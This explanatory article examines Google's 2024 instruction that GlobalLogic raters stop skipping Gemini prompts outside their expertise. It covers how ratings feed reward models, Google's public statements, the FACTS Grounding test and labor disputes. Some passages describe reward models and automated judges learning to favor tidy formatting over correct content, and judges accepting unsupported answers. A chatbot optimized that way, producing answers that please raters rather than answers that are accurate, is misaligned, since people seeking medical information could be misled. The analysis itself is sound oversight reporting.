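# Google's 2024 instruction that Gemini raters stop skipping prompts outside their expertise

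## What the new instructions told Gemini raters to do

In December 2024, Google changed the guidelines for some of the raters who judge answers from Gemini, its AI chatbot. These raters, who worked for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, had been allowed to skip questions that required expertise they lacked. Under the new guidelines, a rater with no medical training who was given a question about heart disease had to rate as much of the task as they understood and add a note saying they did not know the field.

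The technology news site TechCrunch broke the story after seeing internal guidance and some of the raters' internal messages. Other outlets soon retold it, including Engadget in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. These reports repeat TechCrunch's quotations and add no leaked documents of their own, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Google's response is better confirmation, because its spokesperson explained the new language to Engadget and did not deny it in the remarks Engadget published.

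### What raters do, and what their ratings are for

A rater is paid to judge a chatbot's answers against written guidelines. The rater sees a prompt, which is the question or request given to the chatbot, and one or more answers to it. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes two common formats. In a side-by-side rating, the rater sees two models' answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and judges which is better. In the other, the rater scores a single answer.

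GlobalLogic is a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, which completed its purchase of the firm in July 2021. GlobalLogic (2021) reported that it had more than 21,000 people in engineering centers and design studios at the time. The people it brought in for Gemini often had quite different backgrounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot*, from June 2024, describes humanities academics and freelance writers, many of whom came through smaller contracting companies. One of them, Hayes Hightower Cooper, rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other measures. His prompts included which of two Indian cricketers was the better player and what weaknesses different petri dishes have for growing black mold. As a former English teaching assistant, Cooper could judge how clearly an answer about petri dishes was written, but not necessarily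 whether the microbiology was right.

Developers use such ratings in two ways, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

Google uses some ratings to measure how its models compare with others. Google's 2023 report converts each side-by-side rating into a number between −1.5 and 1.5, positive if the rater preferred model A and negative if the rater preferred model B. The average shows which model raters prefer and by how much. When Google compared a Gemini model with an older version of its chatbot, the average favored Gemini by 0.14 in Japanese and 0.1 in German. Google's contractors have also compared Gemini with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, with up to 30 minutes for each prompt, according to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*, which again retells TechCrunch's reporting. A mistaken rating in these comparisons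 makes Google's measurement slightly less accurate but doesn't change the model.

The other use is training. Raters compare candidate answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

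Google's report on a related family of open models, *Gemma* (2024), names the statistical rule that links choices to scores, the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that Gemini's training was similar. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. The reward model therefore learns to predict raters' choices, whatever the reasons behind them. The formula treats a cardiologist's choice and a puzzled novice's choice the same way unless the developer marks or weights them differently.

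*Gemini 2.5* (2025) still lists reward modeling as a stage of training, though Google now also uses the model itself to help with quality control. In December 2024, Google said publicly that the GlobalLogic ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its algorithms.

### The old wording and the new

The old guidelines told raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt" to "please skip this task." Engadget and Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) both print the same words.

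Read literally, this is an instruction, so a rater who knew no mathematics and rated a proof anyway was breaking the guidelines. Journalists mostly describe it as a permission, and in practice it probably worked as one, since raters judged for themselves whether they knew enough. The two examples, coding and math, are narrower than the later controversy, and they are fields where most people know at once that they are lost. Medicine is not on the list, although "e.g." leaves the list open and journalists assume that it covered medical prompts.

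The new text reverses the default: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." It applies to any prompt that needs specialist knowledge, whereas the old clause applied only where the missing expertise was critical to the rating.

Raters were instead told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand." Raters score answers rather than prompts, so "prompt" seems to mean the whole task here. How easily they could follow the instruction depended on the form they were filling in. If the form had separate scores for grammar, clarity and accuracy, a rater could honestly score the first two and leave the third blank or mark it as uncertain. If it required one overall verdict on which of two answers was better, there was no obvious place for a partial judgment, and the rater's opinion of the prose would become the verdict. The published quotations do not show which kind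 of form GlobalLogic's raters had, and it may well have varied from project to project.

Raters who evaluated a prompt without knowing the subject also had to add a note in the system saying so. The old procedure didn't need this note because those raters would have skipped the prompt.

Raters could still skip a prompt for two reasons. The first was missing material. Engadget describes this as a big chunk of the information being absent, while Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* says the whole prompt or the whole answer has to be missing. The second was harmful content that raters may evaluate only after signing special consent forms. Raters who understood nothing about the subject still had to submit a rating, presumably based on layout and tone.

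### One cardiology prompt under both sets of rules

Techzine illustrates the change with a niche cardiology question that reaches a rater with no scientific background. Suppose the prompt asks which antibiotics a person with an inherited heart-rhythm disorder should avoid, and the chatbot has produced two fluent answers that list different drugs.

| Stage | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
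| Deciding whether to rate | The rater lacks critical expertise and skips (reported) | Lack of expertise is no longer a reason to skip. Nothing is missing and no consent form applies, so the rater continues (reported) |
| Rating | This rater gives none (reported) | The rater judges the parts they understand (reported). Whether the form separates those parts from the medical content is unknown |
| Leaving a record | Whether the system stored a reason for the skip is unknown | The rater adds a note admitting a lack of knowledge (reported) |
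| What happens next | Whether the prompt went to anyone better qualified is unknown | Whether anyone read the note, discounted the rating or asked for a second one is unknown |

Under the old system, skipping a question about the heart may not have sent it to a cardiologist. In Label Studio, a widely available program for this kind of work, skipped tasks are not automatically matched to experts, though there is no sign that Google or GlobalLogic used it. According to Label Studio's *Skipping tasks*, a skipped task moves from one worker's queue to another worker on the same queue, and it stays undone if everyone skips it. The person who finally accepts it could be a cardiologist or just a more confident novice. In the paid version, according to HumanSignal's *Skipping tasks*, managers can choose what happens to skipped tasks, forbid skipping across a project, or block it for individual tasks.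 A company could therefore build a referral system around the skip button, but it is not known whether GlobalLogic had one.

If Google's engineers used the note to filter ratings, they could keep the rater's opinion on readability, discard any opinion on the drugs, and send the medical part to a physician. That would arguably improve on the old procedure, because a skip yields no information about the answer. But if the notes went unread, the novice's preference for one drug list over the other would count as much as a specialist's.

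Raters who lack expertise can also look the answer up instead of guessing, and an earlier set of rater instructions took roughly this approach. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg on workers at two other firms, Appen and Accenture, who rated Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Their guidelines told them to check for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search," and said they need not perform "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One example covered evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A careful layperson with a reliable source can probably answer a question like that. The antibiotic question is harder because the rater has to know which sources to trust and whether the patient's condition changes the answer.

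How realistic this instruction is depends on how much time raters have. Alba found deadlines as short as three minutes. In The Christian Science Monitor, one GlobalLogic worker described doing close to a thousand tasks a day, or about half a minute each over eight hours. Raters had up to half an hour for comparisons with Claude. "Rate the parts you understand" could therefore mean trying to research the topic on one project and glancing at the formatting on another.

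### The contractor's objection

One contractor complained in an internal message that TechCrunch saw, asking whether the point of skipping wasn't "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better?" Android Authority reports that other raters voiced similar worries in internal chats.

The objection is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about the bottom row of the table, that skipped prompts reached better-qualified people. If they did, the new rule replaced informed ratings with uninformed ones. If skipped prompts mostly went unrated, the rule produced partial ratings where there had been none, and whether that is worse depends on what Google did with them. The contractor's message is good evidence of how at least one rater understood the old system, but much weaker evidence of how the system worked, because raters often see little beyond their own tasks. The Bard workers who spoke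 to Alba, for example, did not know where their feedback went.

The objection has some support in standards that part of Google had already accepted. The *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, advise developers to match tasks to workers' skills and expertise. Partnership on AI reports in *AI is powered by data enrichment workers* that it wrote the guidelines with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that DeepMind adopted them throughout. The guidelines recommend matching mainly to keep projects on schedule and to prevent workers from losing money on wasted or rejected tasks. They address accuracy less directly, saying that keeping a consistent workforce on complex tasks can improve the data.

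The sharpest worry was about medicine. Techzine reports that raters sometimes had to assess highly technical answers about rare diseases with no background in the subject, and raises the possibility that Gemini would give the public more wrong health information as a result. The coverage includes no example of a wrong medical answer traced to the new rule.

### What the leak leaves open

The leaked sentences give the rule but not the reason for it. To Android Authority, Google seemed to be lowering its standards to process more data. That is plausible, but it is the outlet's impression, not something it found in a document. Google might equally have wanted opinions on style for every prompt, including difficult ones, or have found that raters were skipping tasks they could handle.

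The rule applied to GlobalLogic's raters, but there is no public record of how many it covered, which projects they worked on, or what share of prompts they had been skipping. The change could therefore have affected a small or large part of the data. Some raters were already working outside their expertise before December 2024. In 2023, the Appen and Accenture workers were assessing answers about medication doses and state laws, although Google replied that some of those who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead.

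Measuring the effect on Gemini would require comparing the accuracy of its specialist answers before and after the change while holding the rest of its development fixed. Outsiders cannot do this, and Google's preview of a new generation, Gemini 2.0, in the same month makes the effect even harder to isolate. People other than raters also check Gemini's answers. In the National Academy of Medicine's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI*, an expert panel evaluates nutrition information from Gemini's models.

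Google publishes little about its instructions to raters. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, includes a question about the instructions Google gives the people who produce its data. Google cited its work with the Partnership on AI but did not supply the instructions, and the Stanford researchers gave it no credit. The few sentences that TechCrunch obtained and the Bard guidelines that workers passed to Bloomberg in 2023 are among the few instructions to raters that the public has been able to read.

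## Google's response and what its technical documents say

Google sent Engadget a statement shortly after the site published its article, and Engadget added it to the article on the morning of December 19, 2024. That afternoon, Android Authority published a slightly different version, which Google spokesperson Shira McNamara had given to TechCrunch. Neither outlet says whether Google had declined to comment before TechCrunch first published its story.

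Only one sentence differs between the versions of Google's statement in Android Authority and Engadget. In Android Authority's version, raters "do not solely review answers for content" and also give feedback on style and format. In Engadget's, they give feedback on "more than just the content of the answers." The meaning is the same, and in both Google acknowledges that raters judge content. It then states that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work.

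The statement describes raters across Google's products and mentions neither GlobalLogic nor the new rule. Separately, a spokesperson told Engadget that the rule would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy because raters would judge only the parts of a prompt they understood. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test of chatbots' accuracy that Google had released that week.

Google had five defenses: ratings do not directly affect the algorithms, raters judge style as well as content, ratings are useful in aggregate, raters judge only what they understand, and a separate test checks accuracy. The first matters most because, if it is true in the ordinary sense of the words, a confused rater can't make Gemini's answers worse.

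### How ratings entered Gemini's training

*Gemini*, Google's 2023 technical report, describes the company's training process. After training a model on a very large body of text and images, Google collects prompts that resemble what users ask. Some are synthetic, and the rest come from vendors or licensed sources. Google then trains the model on example answers written by human experts or generated by another model, sometimes with a person revising the generated answer.

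Google then trains a reward model and uses it for RLHF. It repeats these two steps, collecting new feedback from raters to improve the reward model as the chatbot changes.

Google collected this feedback on several qualities, including factuality and safety. The report's description of the safety work comes close to the cardiology example. Google listed about 20 kinds of harmful response, including ungrounded medical advice, and wrote prompts likely to provoke them. People then compared the resulting answers, and Google added their preferences to the reward model's training data. The report does not say what qualifications those people had. It mentions experts as writers of example answers, but calls the people who compare answers simply "human raters."

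Google says it collects comparisons partly because, for many capabilities, choosing the better answer is easier than writing an ideal one. This is clearly true of a wedding toast but less true of a list of antibiotics, where someone who could not write the list may be no better at choosing between two of them.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a predicted share of votes, also works in reverse, and so it shows what the reward model would learn from such a choice. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A, the gap between the scores that fits their votes best is

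*a* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose seven of ten raters prefer the neater of two lists of antibiotics. The best-fitting gap in reward scores is 0.85 in its favor, whether or not the drugs on it are safe. If a cardiologist then votes for the other list, the gap shrinks to 0.56, but the neater list still scores higher. A real reward model learns from a great many prompts and won't fit any single pair exactly. It learns patterns that hold across them, and a preference for neat lists is easy to learn.

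Human feedback also made a measurable difference to the finished product. In Google's tests on questions about images, raters favored a Gemini model trained with RLHF over one trained only on example answers by 0.223 on the scale from −1.5 to 1.5. On coding prompts, the largest Gemini gained 0.13 over the mid-sized one. Because the prompts were different, comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of the RLHF effect's size.

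In at least one case, Google used human ratings to decide what went into the model's training data. When it translated training examples into other languages, at least three people rated each translation, and Google kept it if most of them judged it accurate. With three raters, two mistaken ratings were enough to let in a bad translation.

### When Google's sentence would be true

If Google used the GlobalLogic ratings only to measure its models, and trained nothing on them, McNamara's sentence is simply correct.

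Human ratings probably also help train Google's automated raters, which are AI models that score another model's answers in place of a person. Google designed the ones in the 2023 report to imitate human preferences, and used them to guide development and monitor its live products. It does not describe the data behind them, but a model can hardly imitate human preferences without examples, and human raters are the obvious source.

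| What Google does with a rating | What the rating changes | Is it true that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms"? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares finished models | Google's view of which model is better | Yes |
| Builds an automated rater | The scores that the automated rater gives later | Yes, though the effect returns if Google trains or selects models with those scores |
| Trains a reward model | The scores that the chatbot learns to earn | Only if "directly" excludes anything that passes through the reward model |
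| Filters training data | The examples that the chatbot learns from | Hard to defend, unless "algorithms" means only the training code |

Google has not disclosed which of these uses applied to the ratings covered by the new rule. The 2023 report is a year older than the rule and does not identify GlobalLogic's part in the work, so it can't show that the statement was false. It does show that Google used human ratings in training as well as measurement, which readers could not tell from the statement alone. When Google defended its raters' work again in 2025, it kept the word "directly" but widened the denial to "our algorithms or models," according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

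Google makes a similar claim about the roughly 16,000 contract raters who judge its search results. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that the guidelines for those raters state that no single rating can directly change how a page appears in Search. Consistent with that statement, court records have since shown that the ratings together supply some of the data that Google's ranking systems learn from. Search is a different product, and this history is not evidence about GlobalLogic's ratings, but it is a good reason to read "directly" narrowly.

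Ratings used only to measure a product can still shape it, because people act on measurements. Rijo reports that in 2023 Google ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments with its search raters, as part of a testing program that led to 4,781 launches. Google used ratings in a similar way to develop its Gemma models. *Gemma* reports that Google chose the mix of example answers by having a larger AI model compare answers from a test version with answers from a baseline version, on prompts that covered factuality among other things. Google tuned some of the settings for RLHF in much the same way. If an automated rater has learned people's preference for tidy formatting, choices like these will favor tidy formatting too, without any human rating directly affecting the chatbot.

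### Style, averages and partial ratings

Google has a stronger argument when it points out that raters judge more than content. Someone who knows nothing about the heart can still notice that an answer ignores half the question or buries its main point. Google has used rating forms suited to this kind of judgment. In one evaluation from the 2023 report, raters saw an answer and a list of the prompt's separate instructions, sometimes dozens of them, and marked whether the answer had followed each one. Gemini's largest model followed 87.4% of the individual instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 54.1% of its answers. A layperson can do much of this checking on a medical prompt, such as confirming that an answer compares exactly three drugs and stays under 200 words.

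If Google wanted nonspecialists to judge style and format, though, the new rule was an odd way to ask. Google could have told raters to score only the writing when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Instead, it told them to rate the parts they understood and let them decide which parts those were. This works for raters who know where their knowledge stops. But a rater could easily read a fluent paragraph about drug interactions, believe they understood it, and follow the instruction in good faith while rating medical claims they cannot assess.

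The spokesperson's assurance about accuracy also depends on this. If raters judge only formatting, their ratings contain neither errors nor information about medicine, and Google would need another way to check whether Gemini's specialist answers were correct.

Using ratings in aggregate doesn't fill that gap, because averaging removes errors that vary from rater to rater but preserves any error that most raters share. The two remaining possibilities are to rely less on human raters in training and to test accuracy separately, and Google has pursued both.

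### The move toward automated rewards

By mid-2025, human ratings were one source of feedback among several. *Gemini 2.5* still lists human preference data among Google's training materials, but it describes a new focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards." A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A model-based reward comes from another AI model's assessment of the answer. Google gives no figures for how much of the feedback now comes from people.

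Verifiable rewards work best in mathematics and programming, the two fields the old guidelines listed as reasons to skip a prompt. A computer can run the code or compare the final number, so a rater's ignorance of calculus matters less than it once did. Verifiable rewards help less in medicine, because a program can seldom check whether a paragraph of advice suits a particular patient. The reward for that paragraph therefore has to come from a person's judgment or a model's.

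A model may well draw on more cardiology knowledge than a generalist rater, someone not required to have expertise in the field, but its judgments can also be unreliable. In October 2026 Google published guidance for organizations that use automated raters. As *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes it, these raters can favor longer answers, change their verdicts when the options appear in a different order, and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. They can also miss wrong or unsafe answers. A human rater who didn't understand the subject would be prone to most of the same mistakes. The guidance is for people evaluating AI products and does not describe how Google trains Gemini.

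### What FACTS Grounding checks

FACTS Grounding, the accuracy test the spokesperson cited, measures whether an answer is supported by a document supplied with the prompt. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), which announced the test on December 17, reports that the test contains 1,719 examples, 29% of which use medical documents. Each example consists of a document of up to about 20,000 words, a request, and an instruction to answer from that document alone. One medical example pairs a study of pregnancy in women over 40 with a request for a summary of the complications the researchers found.

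Three automated raters score each answer: Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first check that the answer deals with the request, since a chatbot could otherwise avoid errors by being vague. If the request is for a document's main points about wind energy, an answer that only calls it clean but challenging would fail this check. They then compare the answer with the document and count the whole answer as inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim. The final score is the average across all three raters. Google used models from three companies because automated raters tend to score their own output higher, by about 3% on average in this test.

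The test measures whether a document supports an answer, which is different from whether the answer is true. Suppose the document is an old leaflet recommending an antibiotic that doctors no longer give to people with a certain heart-rhythm disorder. An answer that repeats the recommendation passes because it is fully grounded, while one that adds a correct warning from the model's own knowledge fails because the warning isn't in the leaflet. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the test, states that the test does not measure accuracy against general world knowledge.

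The test also leaves out the kind of prompts that the GlobalLogic rule was about. Jacovi and colleagues told the people who wrote the requests to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, then removed by hand any examples that did. This makes sense for a test of careful reading, but it doesn't address the contractors' worry about rating specialist answers. A high score would show that Gemini can summarize a medical paper without inventing things, but not whether it answers a patient's question correctly.

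Even within these limits, the automated raters often accepted unsupported claims. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same project, compared the original three raters with two replacements on 320 answers that people had already rated. The original three used the test's first set of instructions, and the replacements used a revised set. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published accuracy, precision and recall figures.

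| Automated rater | Unsupported answers accepted, out of 68 | Supported answers rejected, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (original) | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) |
| GPT-4o (original) | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (replacement) | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 (replacement) | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) |

Jacovi and colleagues had found lower rates on a different set of about 400 answers, where the original three models accepted between 32% and 56% of the unsupported ones. On both sets, the test that Google cited in December 2024 missed a large share of the errors it was meant to catch. The replacement models are stricter, but they reject more good answers than Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o did.

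In December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later, on the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. The automated raters were stricter by then, which helps explain the lower scores, so the drop is not evidence that the models got worse.

Google has since added tests that come closer to measuring accuracy in the ordinary sense. According to Google DeepMind (2025), FACTS Grounding is now one of four parts of a larger suite run by Kaggle, Google's data science platform. Another part, FACTS Parametric, tests whether a model can answer factual questions from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding but only 30.7% on the memory questions, so a model can be fairly faithful to the documents it is given and still do much worse without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the memory questions, at 76.4%, than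 on grounding.

Google's models have kept improving at this kind of recall. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on AA-Omniscience, an outside test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But recall is only part of what a specialist would check. Every question in FACTS Parametric asks for a single fact from Wikipedia, whereas the antibiotic question requires a model to combine several facts and apply them to one patient.

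## What later reports say about the raters and their work

Many Gemini raters had advanced degrees, but a doctorate in one field doesn't qualify someone to judge answers in another. The GlobalLogic raters who described their backgrounds to reporters included a schoolteacher, a scholar of English and an anthropologist, but no physicians.

### Generalist raters and super raters

GlobalLogic had for years employed generalist raters to judge Google's search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarizes a *Wired* investigation. In 2023 it added a group called super raters to work on Google's AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that one of the first 25 was Ricardo Levario, who had spent almost a decade in elementary schools and heard from a recruiter looking for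 teachers. By the summer of 2023, GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week.

The "super" in "super rater" seems to have referred to education in general. Goreja's *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, which also draws on Wired, describes people with advanced degrees in particular fields, including writers and teachers. Fraizer reports that super raters usually had a master's degree or doctorate, and that GlobalLogic paid them more than generalists for the same kind of work. In a survey run by raters and published with the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, generalists earned an average of $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85. If both groups really did the same work, a prompt about heart disease could have gone to a generalist or to a super rater with a doctorate in literature, and neither would have been much help in judging what the response said about drugs.

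Generalists' work also became harder. Outlook Business reports that GlobalLogic gave them increasingly complex tasks, often without a raise.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a similar account from a scientist with a PhD. The scientist said that recruiters had wanted experts in specific areas of biology, and that many of the PhDs did work on one specialized task but otherwise did the same work as people without advanced degrees. The report does not name the scientist's employer, which may not have been GlobalLogic, but the account shows that a company in this business could send a task to specialists when it wanted to.

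### How much time raters had

Raters can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by looking things up, if they have time. The contractors who compared Gemini with Claude had up to 30 minutes for each prompt. The Decoder, summarizing a TechCrunch report from late December 2024, says they judged the answers on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness. Google DeepMind said it does not use Anthropic's models to improve Gemini directly, but confirmed that it compares results across models, which is the kind of measurement Google says its ratings are for.

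Other raters had much less time. Mariangela Mihai, the anthropologist, told The Christian Science Monitor that she and a team of four got through 12,000 queries in four days. If the team included her, each person averaged about 750 a day, or one every 38 seconds over an eight-hour shift. In 2025, a worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she spent all day checking facts and had five minutes for each task.

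If two answers about antibiotics each list six drugs, a rater with five minutes has 25 seconds to check each drug, including reading time. Half an hour would allow two and a half minutes per drug, which is enough to consult a reliable reference, though perhaps not to work out how the patient's condition changes the advice.

In an interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, recalled that when raters didn't know something, their instructions were to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on." This is a poor way to check Gemini's work, because Gemini will probably repeat its own mistakes. For example, if it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe, it will probably say so again when the rater asks, and the rater will then mark the original answer as accurate. Lauzon's account doesn't show how many teams worked this way.

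The union's survey suggests that time pressure was common across the industry. Of the 160 data workers who responded, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because of the time limit. Under the rule reported in December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip only for missing material or certain harmful content, so running out of time was not an approved reason.

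These percentages are a rough guide at best. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and the respondents worked for 28 companies. The union's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), also makes one problem sound worse than the full results do. It reports that 87% "regularly" received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. In the full results, 46% said this happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said it happened at least once a month. Inadequate training is also different from lacking medical knowledge, since a badly written rating guide could confuse even a cardiologist.

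### The 2025 testimony about medical answers

In September 2025, the Guardian published interviews with raters, which Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarized for Futurism. Raters with no special expertise were checking the accuracy of answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One woman, under pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, imagined someone sitting in a car after a diagnosis and "googling what I'm editing."

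This is better evidence of practice than the leaked guidelines, which showed what raters were supposed to do but not which prompts they received. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's earlier assurance that raters would judge only the parts they understood. A rater checking the accuracy of advice about chemotherapy can judge very little of it without understanding the medicine.

But the testimony cannot show how often raters received such tasks, or whether their mistakes affected Gemini's answers. Tangermann's summary doesn't say whether an oncologist reviewed the woman's work, and it doesn't connect her assignment to the new rule. Raters were already getting specialist questions before December 2024.

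Google replied that raters provide "external feedback" that helps it measure its systems, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." That may be true of ratings, but the woman said she was editing. Levario told Fraizer that he often rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Outlook Business also describes super raters rewriting Gemini's responses.

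Google's 2023 technical report describes people revising model-written answers, which then serve as training examples for the chatbot. If Google used the chemotherapy edits in this way, Gemini would have learned directly from the rater's wording, without a reward model in between. Google has not said whether it did, and the part of its reply that Futurism quotes does not mention editing.

A worker at Cynet, another GlobalLogic subcontractor, gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity the most specific medical example, a model's suggestion that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs cause. The worker called this "completely false." But in 2013 the American Academy of Neurology concluded, based on a trial in hospital patients with schizophrenia, that ginkgo extract probably does help with the condition. The model's response may well have overstated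 the evidence, and the worker was right to worry about people treating themselves, but a rater who marked the suggestion as simply false would also have been wrong.

The coverage relies on fewer sources than the number of articles suggests. Levario appears in stories based on The Nation's, Bloomberg's and Wired's reporting. Lauzon spoke to Wired and is quoted in the union's report, while Rachael Sawyer, a generalist rater, spoke to both The Nation and the Guardian. Several of these people were also campaigning for better pay, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how common the problem was. Their campaigning is no reason to disbelieve them about the tasks they did, and their accounts of tight deadlines agree with those of raters who spoke to the Monitor in 2024.

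### What became of the skipping rule

No later account describes Google or GlobalLogic withdrawing the rule. AWU-CWA and TechEquity still presented it as Google's policy in September 2025, but they cite TechCrunch's original story, so they may not have checked whether the rule had changed.

The union also writes that raters had previously passed specialist prompts to someone with more knowledge, but in the leaked text of the old guidelines, the only instruction is to skip the task. The union may have learned about a referral system from its members, but the only evidence it cites is TechCrunch's article.

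Raters could still skip harmful content that required a consent form, but this exception did not always work smoothly. Sawyer told the Guardian that nobody had asked her to sign a form during onboarding, although her work involved distressing content. Fraizer reports that she later received a waiver and decided not to sign it, and her working conditions stayed the same. Another Cynet worker told the union that signing was mandatory.

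### The union complaint and the layoffs

On February 18, 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint against GlobalLogic with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the union accused GlobalLogic of restricting discussion of pay and firing Levario for raising it. The union said around 1,800 GlobalLogic employees did "rating, labeling and training" for Google's AI products. That is a rough upper limit on how many GlobalLogic raters the new rule could have covered at that time.

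Google responded that these raters were employees of Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions. Even if this is legally correct, it doesn't settle who is responsible for the quality of the ratings, because Google can set the guidelines and use the results without employing the raters.

The complaint was still open in December 2025, with no decision or settlement listed on the NLRB's public docket, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025). The union had filed a second charge over a dismissal in May 2025, and the docket for that case, also titled *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), showed no outcome as of April 2026. That month the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group, writers and design analysts at Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer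 Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can contest that ruling in court.

Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's rater workforce shrank from 1,800 in January 2025 to about 1,400 by May. More than 200 raters on Google's AI projects, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in August, according to Goreja. Outlook Business reports that workers also accused GlobalLogic of gradually replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones. If so, the company was losing people who had at least learned where chatbots tend to go wrong.

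The dispute may also have made it harder for raters to help each other. GlobalLogic banned its internal social channels during working hours, and Fraizer reports that it forbade content moderators to ask one another too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Such restrictions could keep a rater who doesn't know whether a drug is safe from asking a colleague who does.

### Using ratings to automate rating

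Some raters believed they were training their own replacements. Goreja, again citing Wired, reports that internal documents suggest GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could take over the raters' work. HR Grapevine (2025) differs slightly, describing GlobalLogic as developing the AI itself. Both accounts rely on the same documents, but a Digitive worker on Google projects independently told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had "rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks."

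If raters who knew nothing about antibiotics had kept choosing the neater list, an automated rater trained on their choices would probably keep scoring neat lists higher after those raters had left. Google could reduce the problem by having physicians supply the medical examples.

The plan also bears on Google's denial, because an automated rater is itself a model. If Google trained one on these ratings, the ratings directly affected a model, even if that model wasn't Gemini. Google could fairly reply that it meant the models in its products. The reports describe a system that could automate rating, but they do not establish that Google ever used it.

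## Experiments on people judging answers outside their field

The harm an unqualified rating does depends on how often someone who doesn't know the field still picks the better answer. There is no public figure for Gemini's raters, but similar experiments with scientists, lay readers and crowd workers allow rough estimates of *p*, the chance that a rater picks the better of two answers. A *p* of 0.5 is the same as guessing at random.

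### Hard science questions

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't settle them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes with full access to the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who had a PhD in the field, or were working toward one, got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged flawed.

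A side-by-side rating offers two options, not four. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the outsiders' score of 34% on four options corresponds to 56% on two, and the experts' scores correspond to 77% and 83%. So *p* would be about 0.56 for the outsiders and about 0.8 for the experts.

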